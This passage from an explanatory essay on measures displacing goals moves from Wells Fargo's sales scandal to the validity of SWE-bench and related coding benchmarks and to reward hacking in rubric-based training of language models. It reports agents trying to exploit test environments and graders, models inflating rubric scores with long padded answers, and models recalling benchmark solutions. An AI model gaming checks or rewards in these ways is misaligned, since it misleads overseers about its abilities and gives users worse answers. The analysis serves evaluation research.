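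Tolstedt may have forgotten what she knew in 2004. Bentley's players also understood chess before they had a boss, and ten games were enough to bias them. But the directors could not ask Tolstedt about this, because she declined an interview on legal advice. She would also have acted the same way if she had simply ranked profit above quality.

John Stumpf, the chief executive, provided clearer evidence of reification, though with a different measure. In November 2013, after the *Los Angeles Times* had exposed some of the practices, he asked how many employees the bank was dismissing for sales violations. The answer was about 1% a year, and he and other leaders took it as proof that nearly everyone was behaving well. But the figure counted only people the bank had caught. If it caught one offender in five, 5% of the staff would have been offending. Stumpf did not have to read the number this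 way to earn a bonus, and he took comfort from it while regional managers were warning that the sales goals themselves were the problem.

Wells Fargo also complicates the finding that several measures are safer than one, because the bank had several. Pay depended on profit and customer experience as well as sales, and from 2010 district managers could lose part of their incentive pay if customers put money into fewer than 85% of new accounts. Employees faked these measures too. In Arizona, the regional leader Pam Conboy told a district manager to keep branches above 87.5% but warned of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". The bank had introduced the funding rate to show whether customers wanted their accounts, but she was treating a perfect score as a sign of missed sales. Using more measures may help honest managers see that each is partial, but it does little to stop managers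 from falsifying them all out of fear.

Even so, the bank's leaders could have learned a good deal from the funding rate. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, and the true fall was probably larger, since simulated funding would have raised the rate. By 2016 it exceeded 95%. Much of this recovery was presumably real, because suspected simulated funding was declining by then.

The directors put most of the blame on Tolstedt's division and its sales model. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, objected that they had largely ignored the board's own role. The objection is fair, so the directors' account of who knew what deserves some caution. Their evidence about the branches is more reliable because it agrees with the regulator's.

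The fake accounts were fraud committed under pressure, and surrogation among senior managers is a plausible reason why the pressure lasted so long. The experimenters' test can no longer be applied to the bank, because the scandal had already exposed the flaws in its product sales goals when it announced their end in September 2016. We therefore can't tell what managers would have gone on believing if the incentive had been removed without a scandal.

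### Wanting the number

In August 2007 Shelley Freeman, who ran Wells Fargo's Los Angeles region, emailed her staff that they were at 99% of their product goal. She wrote, "I hate numbers that start with 9!" and preferred numbers with three digits. This may have been only a pep talk, but it reads as though she had come to want the number itself, whatever she believed about its connection with customers.

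The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls this kind of change value capture. A person begins with rich and rather vague values, enters an institution that offers a simple, usually numerical version of them, and lets that version replace them. Surrogation is a mistake about what a measure shows, whereas value capture is a change in a person's aims and may involve no mistake.

Suppose a woman starts walking for her health and buys a step counter. If she surrogates, she believes that 10,000 steps make a healthy day, and a doctor can talk her out of it. If the counter has captured her values, she knows that steps are not health but keeps walking late at night on a sore knee because the counter shows 9,400. Telling her that the measure is imperfect, adding a second measure or letting her explain herself will not help. Bentley's last round could not detect such a change in values, because it paid players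 to predict winners and so tested what they believed about the game.

Nguyen's *The Score*, published in January 2026, extends the argument to institutions. The University of Utah's *Faculty Fellow C. Thi Nguyen’s New Book ‘The Score’ Shines Light* (2026) gives the example of universities that use algorithms to raise graduation rates, though these rates don't measure whether students became more curious or reflective. Nguyen also asks why scores are fun in games but deadening in official rankings. One difference is that a chess player who desperately wants to win can stop caring about winning when the game is over, while university administrators have to keep caring about their graduation rate.

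Value capture is harder to establish than surrogation. People's aims often change for the better. For example, a student who enrols to get a job may come to care about high marks because they reflect good work. To call a change capture, one has to judge that the new aim is poorer than the old, and the person whose aim changed may disagree. Freeman came to share that judgement, writing in 2012 that rankings encouraged more bad behaviour than good and apologising for the years she had spent proclaiming Los Angeles number one.

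### Surrogation by design

Some executives encourage surrogation among their staff. Jeff Reinking, Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton studied 27 managers, from executives to middle management, and found that executives deliberately designed dashboards, which display a firm's main measures, so that operational managers would treat the measures as the strategy. The operational managers believed that the measures matched the strategy and that using them improved performance. MIT Sloan Management Review approves of much the same thing at firms such as Google and Amazon, writing that "their KPIs [key performance indicators] are their strategy". It argues that companies get into trouble because their leaders take too little care over what they measure.

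Treating a measure as the strategy can be sensible. A warehouse supervisor can focus on getting parcels out within a day without thinking about what customers value, as long as somebody else does. But Reinking and colleagues' evidence that it works is weak, because it consists of managers' own opinions of performance. A manager who mistakes the dashboard for the strategy will think performance is good whenever the numbers on the dashboard are good.

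The arrangement also relies on people at the top to notice when the measure fails, although those lower down usually see it first. At Wells Fargo, regional leaders pressed head office to stop rewarding staff for selling extra checking accounts to customers who already had one. They could object because they had not surrogated, but the executives they pressed were defending the goals.

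## SWE-bench: automated tests in place of a maintainer's review

Anyone can read the code of an open-source software project and propose changes, and the project's maintainers decide which changes are good enough. A user reports a bug or asks for a feature in a short text called an issue. Somebody writes a set of code changes, called a patch, and submits it in a pull request. A maintainer reads the patch to judge whether it solves the problem, breaks anything else and fits the way the project is written, then merges it or asks for changes. Since 2023, AI developers have used a benchmark called SWE-bench, and its successors, to measure how well language models write such patches. A computer runs tests on each patch, and no maintainer reads it.

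### From a merged fix to a test item

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to twelve popular Python projects. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests, which are short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result. They ran the new tests on the code before and after each fix, and kept the fix only if at least one test failed before it and passed afterwards. This left 2,294 items.

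For each item, the model receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and the code as it stood before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to write a patch without seeing the tests. The fail-to-pass tests check whether the patch resolves the issue, and the pass-to-pass tests check that whatever worked before still works. A patch has to pass all of them to count as resolving the issue, and the model's score is the percentage of issues it resolves. The best model in 2023, Claude 2, scored 1.96%.

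One item comes from SymPy, an algebra library, where a function crashed on a user's expression, (2\*x)/(x-1). The hidden test runs the function on the same expression and checks the answer, so any sensible fix will pass.

Programmers wrote each test in SWE-bench to check one particular fix, which a maintainer also read. SWE-bench uses the tests to judge other fixes, which may work quite differently and which nobody reads. On Kane's account of validity, this new use needs a new argument. About 60% of the items have only one fail-to-pass test, so whether a model is counted as having solved the problem often depends on a single test.

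### Filtering to 500 problems

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) supplied part of that argument. The company hired 93 software developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen items, with three checking each item. In one faulty item, a user of the scikit-learn library had noticed that the code ignored a setting called "copy". The hidden test required a warning in the exact words the project had settled on during a discussion the model had no access to.

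The developers rated each item from 0 to 3 on how underspecified the issue was and on how far the tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped an item if any of the three developers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or reported another major problem. This removed 68.3% of the items and left about 540. The company selected 500 of these, keeping as many as possible of those that would take a person more than an hour. GPT-4o, which had solved 16% of the original benchmark, solved 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified.

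The filter screened mainly for tests that would reject a good patch. Developers rated every item on this, but they could report tests that would accept a bad patch only in a box for other comments.

### From "resolved" to "can solve"

The benchmark's terminology made it easy to confuse a model's score with its ability. A patch that passes the tests is called "resolved", and OpenAI wrote that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". It also described the benchmark as measuring models' ability to solve real-world software issues. A reader who sees a score of 60% will naturally conclude that the model can solve 60% of such issues. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, find the same confusion throughout AI evaluation, and compare it to headlines about GPT-4 passing the bar exam, as though passing were the same as being able to practise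 law.

SWE-bench Verified became the gold standard, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark*, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chinese developers competed for small leads on it. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) says that companies also used such scores to choose which coding tools to buy.

OpenAI also used SWE-bench in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking catastrophic risks. The benchmark was one of several evaluations used to judge whether a model had reached the "Medium" level of risk from acting autonomously. A score that was too low could hide a danger, which is why OpenAI had wanted to remove impossible items. The company warned at the time that models had probably seen some of the tasks in training and that the benchmark covered only a narrow part of this risk. Like the cautions in the introduction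 to DSM-IV, these warnings were not repeated when the score was cited.

### Asking the maintainers

In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a comparison of the tests with the maintainers' review they had replaced. It recruited four active maintainers from three of the twelve projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 of the 500 issues. The patches were written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

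The maintainers reviewed each patch in their usual review system and decided whether to accept it or request changes. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it. In the main analysis, the maintainers reviewed only patches that had passed the tests, and METR counted those that had failed as rejected.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the human patches on which the benchmark is based. The projects had merged all of these, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Some of this was disagreement over finishing touches, since they judged about 85% of the human patches to be at least four fifths of the way to being mergeable. Still, a model whose patches were as good as the human ones would have scored about 68% with these reviewers, so METR expressed each result as a share of that figure. If maintainers accept patches for 34% of the issues, the adjusted score is

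34 ÷ 68 = 50%

Every human patch passes the tests by construction, so test scores need no adjustment. If a model passes the tests on 70% of the issues and the maintainers accept its patches for 34%, the gap is 36 points before the adjustment and 20 after it. In METR's data, the gap averaged 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even after the adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

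The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict with good patches from people and from models. But they may have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects, and judged them more leniently. If so, 68% is too high a baseline and the adjusted scores for the models are too low.

Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches. Some patches did not fix the problem or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The tests were designed to catch the first two kinds of problem but not the third, so the third counts against the score only if people take the score to mean that a patch is ready to merge. The reasons shifted as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than its predecessor, but maintainers also rejected more of its patches because they did not work. Maintainers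 more often rejected Claude 4 Opus's patches only for code quality, and GPT-5 was considerably weaker on quality than the Claude models.

METR also estimated the length of task that each model could complete with a 50% success rate, measuring length by the time a person would need. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the estimate was about 50 minutes when success meant passing the tests and about 8 minutes when it meant a maintainer's approval. These estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks are very long or very short.

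The evidence that the gap is growing is much weaker. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5, so the difference could be due to chance. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The difference disappeared in the scikit-learn results.

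METR did not conclude that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers reviewed old issues without their usual automatic checks. METR made the task easier for the models in one respect, by telling maintainers to overlook a lack of new tests. The study ran all the models with one agent program, and none of the models was released after 2025, so its results don't show how often maintainers would accept patches from the much stronger models of late 2026.

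### Two audits by OpenAI

A few weeks earlier, OpenAI had found faults of the opposite kind. The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported.

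They found that 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue did not mention. For example, the tests for one problem in the pylint project import a function called "get_annotation", so a patch that does the same work under another name fails at once. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not describe. One issue in SymPy described a single fault in a function, but the original fix dealt with three, and the tests covered them all.

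About 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed. If nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 83.6%, so the best models were already close to that score.

GPT-5.2 still solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called "edit_only", which the issue did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to see what they could recall. All three reproduced original fixes or descriptions for certain tasks, in some cases word for word. Researchers call this contamination, and it means that a higher score may reflect better memory.

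OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised others to use SWE-bench Pro. The Decoder saw a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate rivals' scores. But OpenAI published examples that anyone can check, including some involving its own model.

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to avoid these faults. It has 1,865 problems from 41 projects, and the original fixes average 107 lines across four files. To limit contamination, they took public code only from projects whose licences discourage commercial developers from training on it, bought private code from start-ups, and kept 858 problems secret. People wrote the requirements for each task, listed the names the tests required, and checked the tests for relevance.

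OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By then the company had audited this benchmark too. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents investigated by running the tests and reading the surrounding code. A researcher reviewed their findings and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the 731. In a separate review, five engineers checked each suspicious task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

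The best model must have passed at least 56 of the broken tasks, because its score of 80.3% is 587 tasks and only 531 are sound if 200 are broken. On the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105. Some broken tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete fix could pass. The agents found this to be the main fault in about 30 tasks, and the engineers in 69. Even if the model passed all of these, at least two or three dozen passes remain unexplained. It may have guessed unstated requirements from the project's conventions, or it may have remembered the fix, though OpenAI had found contamination to be much rarer in SWE-bench Pro.

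### Why METR and OpenAI found different error rates

METR had also looked for good patches that the tests wrongly failed. It showed maintainers 31 failed patches for 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of the issues, or 3.7%. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two samples were very different.

OpenAI examined the problems that a strong model kept failing, and unfair tests are bound to be more common among those problems. Suppose that 16 of every 100 problems have tests that reject almost any answer. If a weak model fails 50 problems, the tests account for at most 16 of those failures, or 32%. If a strong model fails only 20, the tests could account for 16 of them, or 80%. The models in METR's study failed between about a third and two thirds of the issues, so a larger share of their failures came from their own mistakes.

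OpenAI's engineers and METR's maintainers also answered different questions. The engineers asked whether a test would reject some correct solution, whereas the maintainers asked whether a particular rejected patch was correct. The answers can differ because an unfair test can also reject a bad patch. METR's sample was very small and not random. Even in a random sample, one case in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. The examples that OpenAI gave from its audit of SWE-bench Verified come from pylint, SymPy and Django, none of which METR covered.

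If the tests wrongly failed more patches than METR found, the models' scores from the maintainers should have been somewhat higher, because METR counted all those patches as rejections. But this would not change the finding that maintainers rejected about half of the patches that passed.

Unfair tests lower the score, while incomplete tests and remembered solutions raise it. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out, and their balance changes as models improve. A weak model gains from incomplete tests and loses little to unfair ones, because it would have failed most of those problems anyway. Near the top of the scale, a two-point difference between models may depend mostly on which one happens to guess a function name used in the tests.

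Using tests was still reasonable. Four maintainers could not have reviewed every patch from every new model, and their own verdicts were inconsistent, since they rejected a third of the patches their projects had merged. Tests were good enough to show that models had improved enormously since Claude 2. The mistake was to use a model's score as an estimate of how much of a maintainer's work it could do. Nobody checked that estimate against maintainers on this scale until the benchmark was more than two years old.

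### Validity in other benchmarks

Coding benchmarks are unusual because their results can be compared with a maintainer's decision. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how their designers had justified them. The 29 experts found that 78.2% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

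The review also depends on judgement. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed with an average kappa of 0.52, so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without submitting to a conference, including some of the most influential.

Bean and colleagues offer eight recommendations, each with a checklist. They advise designers, for example, to define the construct, test for contamination, hold some items back and analyse the models' errors. People could end up filling in a validity checklist just to get it done, as with the surgical checklist. Bean and colleagues partly guard against this by asking designers to publish their answers and explain every item they skip.

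SWE-bench Pro shows that ticking items on a checklist guarantees little by itself. Its designers held back problems, chose their sources to limit contamination, had people check the tests and analysed the models' failures. They could truthfully have ticked all four of those items, yet OpenAI found about 30% of the public tasks broken. Engineers found the faults by reading individual tasks alongside their tests.

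Other researchers try to estimate constructs statistically from many benchmarks at once, much as Spearman derived *g* from school tests. Gilles Gignac and David Ilić had reported a general factor in models' scores and called it "Artificial General Ability". Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this idea on the scores of 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. But this factor also tracked each model's parameter count, and Kearns concludes that it is mostly a stand-in for size.

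This is a better position than psychologists are in, because developers know how large their models are, but nobody can look up the size of a person's *g*. Still, size accounted for only about 47% of the differences in the general factor, and after Kearns removed its effect from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. When he built size into the analysis, he obtained several narrower factors that seemed easier to interpret. They predicted scores on an unseen task better than a rival method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Such a method also could not detect a fault that all the benchmarks share, because if a model has seen the answers to every test, its scores will agree with one another very well.

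### Coding benchmarks at the end of 2026

No single benchmark has replaced SWE-bench Verified. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, combines several benchmarks in its Coding Agent Index. It scores each model together with the agent software that runs it. This makes sense because in 2024, GPT-4's score on a smaller version of SWE-bench ranged from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the software. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code led the index with 70 points, and GPT-6 Astra in Codex had 67.

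*Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* reports that the firm had by then replaced SWE-bench Pro in the index with DeepSWE. People wrote DeepSWE's 113 problems and their tests for the benchmark instead of taking them from past fixes, so there is no published solution for a model to remember. The tests have to allow for many acceptable solutions.

Other designers deal with hidden requirements by stating them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Terminal-Bench 4.0 among its headline results. In one of its tasks, the model must speed up a program that compares networks, and the instructions list exactly what the tests will check, including that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast. This is fairer to the model, but real users seldom write such complete instructions. In ProgramBench, which Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* describes, the model gets a finished program that it can run but not read,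 and must write new code that behaves the same way. The original program serves as the specification, and the new code can take any form.

Gaming recurs on longer tasks. *SWE-Marathon* (2026) has 20 tasks, and an average attempt takes 27 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The best agents solved fewer than 30%, and in 13.8% of attempts they tried to exploit the test environment or the program that checks the answers.

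OpenAI also tracks how often agents finish its own research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task*. This is closer to what people wanted SWE-bench to measure, though outsiders can't rerun it as they can a public benchmark.

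Ganhotra would let leaderboards continue if each published an audit trail. The trail would include the results of any audits, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions and a second score on only the problems that had not been found to be flawed. On SWE-bench Verified, that second score would have shown whether a model's lead came from the 82 flawed problems.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, brought maintainers back into evaluation with *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task setting out what would make a patch to their own project acceptable, and Cognition turned their criteria into a weighted rubric. In October the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. The maintainers' standards now count towards the score, but the maintainers have to write them down before seeing the patch.

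## Rubrics as training rewards for language models

Cognition uses rubrics to score finished coding models. Many developers also use rubrics during training to decide which kinds of answer a model should learn to give, mostly for tasks where no program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, has improved models most on tasks where a program can test a patch or compare a maths solution with the correct one. No such test exists for a reply to a parent who writes that their baby has a fever. Good replies can take many forms, and they have to be accurate, relevant and safe.

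HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics to grade answers in 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote the criteria for each conversation. An answer earns points for meeting most criteria, such as advising the user to see a professional, and loses points for meeting others, such as listing a hormonal contraceptive as non-hormonal. A language model reads the conversation, the answer and a criterion, decides whether the answer meets the criterion, and gives a short reason. A program then adds up the points, subtracts any penalties and divides by the most points an answer could earn.

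### From criteria to a reward

To train a model with rubrics, developers have it write several answers to the same question, and a model judge marks each answer against the question's rubric. A formula turns the marks into a single number, the reward. The training method then makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored above the group's average. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

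(weight of wanted criteria met + weight of unwanted criteria avoided) ÷ weight of all criteria

Suppose a rubric has eight positive criteria and one penalty for making a false claim, each with a weight of 1. A short, entirely true answer meets five of the positive criteria and avoids the penalty. A long answer meets all eight but includes a false claim.

Short answer: (5 + 1) ÷ 9 = 0.67

Long answer: (8 + 0) ÷ 9 = 0.89

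Training on this reward favours the long answer. Further false claims would not lower its score, because the judge records only whether the answer contains any. HealthBench's scoring rule also ranks the long answer higher, at 7/8 against 5/8 for the short one. The short answer would score higher only if a designer raised the penalty's weight above 3.

Doctors could not do all this marking themselves. Each main training run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) had 300 steps, with 64 questions per step and eight answers per question, for a total of 153,600 answers. Each answer is marked against 20 to 30 criteria, so the judge has to give at least three million verdicts.

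### When the judge misapplies the rubric

Training can raise the reward while the answers move away from the quality the reward was meant to represent, which researchers call reward hacking. Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI distinguished two causes in a May 2026 study: the judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, separately on about 12,500 medical questions and about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection that language models had generated. In each field, they trained the model once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate but costs much more to run. They checked both judges against a panel of three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in the training. On the untrained model's answers,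 GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields.

Training increased this error rate. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. When the researchers trained larger models, with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters, the share again began near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

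Training with the weaker judge also led to worse scores on HealthBench. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277. The one trained with GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and stayed close to it.

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to describe how each of 53,447 wrong credits arose. In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35% the judge credited something that the answer implied but never stated, and in 29% it accepted something merely related. The two judges made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many.

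Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested how much a judge's credit depends on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave 82.0% of the credits, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini gave 69.8%. GPT-5.5 may not have deleted everything it should have, but their example shows how a judge can give credit wrongly. A patient with a stent asks how often to have check-ups and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer gets the credit even though it only says that guidelines differ between regions. Surgical teams in Copenhagen similarly got ticks for introductions they had not made.

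### When the rubric leaves something out

A better judge did not solve the second problem. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it compared the answers without the rubric.

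Without the rubric, the judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The changes below come from unrounded averages.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

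The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. To find out why, the researchers had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge had to check. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety disclaimers, which a stock sentence about consulting a doctor is often enough to satisfy.

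The imbalance is understandable, because a rubric writer can list the facts a good answer should contain but not all the ways an answer can mislead or ramble. Sadler's objection to preset criteria for essays applies here too.

As the model's answers to a question met more of the inclusion criteria, they tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). The model did not necessarily become more likely to get each fact wrong. Its answers were longer, which gave it more chances to make errors. The number of errors still matters, because a patient may act on any one of them.

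The judges working without the rubric still had instructions to rate conciseness and to score a short, accurate answer above a long list with several mistakes. The 78.4% therefore shows what they prefer when told to value accuracy and conciseness. Patients presumably value both too, so the result still counts against the rubrics. The researchers also trained only one model for each combination of field and judge, so they could not tell how much the results would vary from run to run.

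Verdicts with and without the rubric conflicted less on HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, they agreed on 58.5% of pairs, compared with 27.8% in the main test. Physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria and put 22.5% of the weight on things to avoid, which may explain the better agreement. But the trained model's answers to these questions had also lengthened much less, so they contained less padding that the rubrics didn't penalize.

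### Whether the criteria or the adding-up is to blame

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, published four months later, found the same reversal in medicine but explained it differently. The study trained Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters and gave their medical answers two scores. Coverage is the score on the criteria that HealthBench provides for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians wrote about the decisions that matter most, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

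In the smaller model, training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Published work usually reports coverage, and a developer who did the same here would announce an improvement. Reification would occur at that point, because the training process has no beliefs about what the score means.

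The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Recommending a needless and risky test changed it by 0.3, and deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about a point, so the drop from deleting the main advice was no larger than the noise.

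They blame the use of a sum, which lets an answer make up for a missed emergency with several easy points. They therefore tried grouping the same criteria and giving credit for a group only if the answer satisfied everything in it. In the nine-criterion example, suppose one group contains the first three wanted criteria and the penalty for a false claim, another the next two criteria, and another the last three. If the short answer meets the first five criteria, it loses only the last group and scores 6/9. The long answer loses the first group, worth four points, because of its false claim, so it scores 5/9. The short answer now scores higher, but only because of how the criteria are grouped. If the penalty were in the last group instead, both answers would score 5/9.

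Grouping the criteria without rewording them raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.9. Having the judge read the whole list and give a single score, which teachers call holistic marking, raised it to 36.7. The researchers' more elaborate method, in which a model rewrote the groups and added conditions for failing them, did about as well (36.8). Limiting the length of answers made them 42% shorter but raised appropriateness only to 27.1.

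Adding up points is therefore part of the cause, but none of these changes recovered even half of what was lost in training. Points are still added across groups, so extra material continued to raise the total. Omissions like those Mahmoud and colleagues found may account for some of the remaining loss. The two explanations are compatible, since a heavy enough penalty could also have kept the long answer in the example from winning.

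The harm occurred in only some fields. The researchers trained a separate model for each of four fields and had two judges, working without a rubric, compare its answers with the untrained model's. The figures are the untrained model's share of wins, excluding ties.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge | GPT-5.6-luna as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
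| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, both judges almost always preferred the trained model, and in dialogue both tended to prefer it. The paper cannot fully explain why writing improved, but it suggests that a model may work extra material into a story or an essay, whereas it just adds such material to the end of a medical answer. In science, two capable judges reached almost opposite conclusions about the same pairs of answers, so a single model's overall verdict is a poor standard for deciding whether a rubric is wrong.

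### How far people have checked the judges

Neither study asked doctors which of two complete answers they would rather give a patient. The overall judgements that conflicted with the rubrics came from language models, which may share blind spots with one another and with the judges used in training. Both teams compared their judges' decisions with people's, but only on single criteria.

Mahmoud and colleagues used about 3,200 verdicts by medical experts and a similar number by scientists. Each member of their panel scored between 79 and 81 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts, about as high as experts score against one another on HealthBench. GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. However, the answers came from older models that had not been trained to satisfy a rubric.

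*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compared DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on HealthBench answers with 60,896 verdicts by physicians. On a different scale, from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.62 and the average physician 0.65. It did worst on criteria about how complex a response should be, scoring 0.45 against the physicians' 0.57, which is a problem because the study is about overlong answers. The best human evidence against the trained medical model is that it failed criteria written by physicians, but a machine judged whether it met them.

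Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared model graders' scores with experts' overall scores in a RAND study, *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*. They used four sets of answers, covering school essays, two kinds of biology task and attempts to draw harmful answers from a model. The best method, giving the grader one rubric and asking for one score, had an average error 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline graders. In several cases it matched or beat human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost, but those graders were non-experts in a small pilot.

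Splitting the rubric into separate criteria consistently gave worse results in RAND's tests. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) nevertheless has its grader judge each criterion separately, to avoid a halo effect. Given five examples, the grader agreed with human markers on 80.7% of criteria for university chemistry answers. However, separating the criteria does not fix a badly written rubric, as the marking of school stories in Western Australia showed.

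### Faults in how people write rubrics

People who write rubrics seldom know all their criteria in advance. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues studied nine practitioners building automatic graders for language model outputs. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but discovered those criteria by grading. The researchers called this criteria drift. It is a particular problem in training because training changes the outputs. Someone who wrote a rubric after reading 2,000-character answers had little reason to penalise padding, and may never see the 6,000-character answers that the rubric later rewards.

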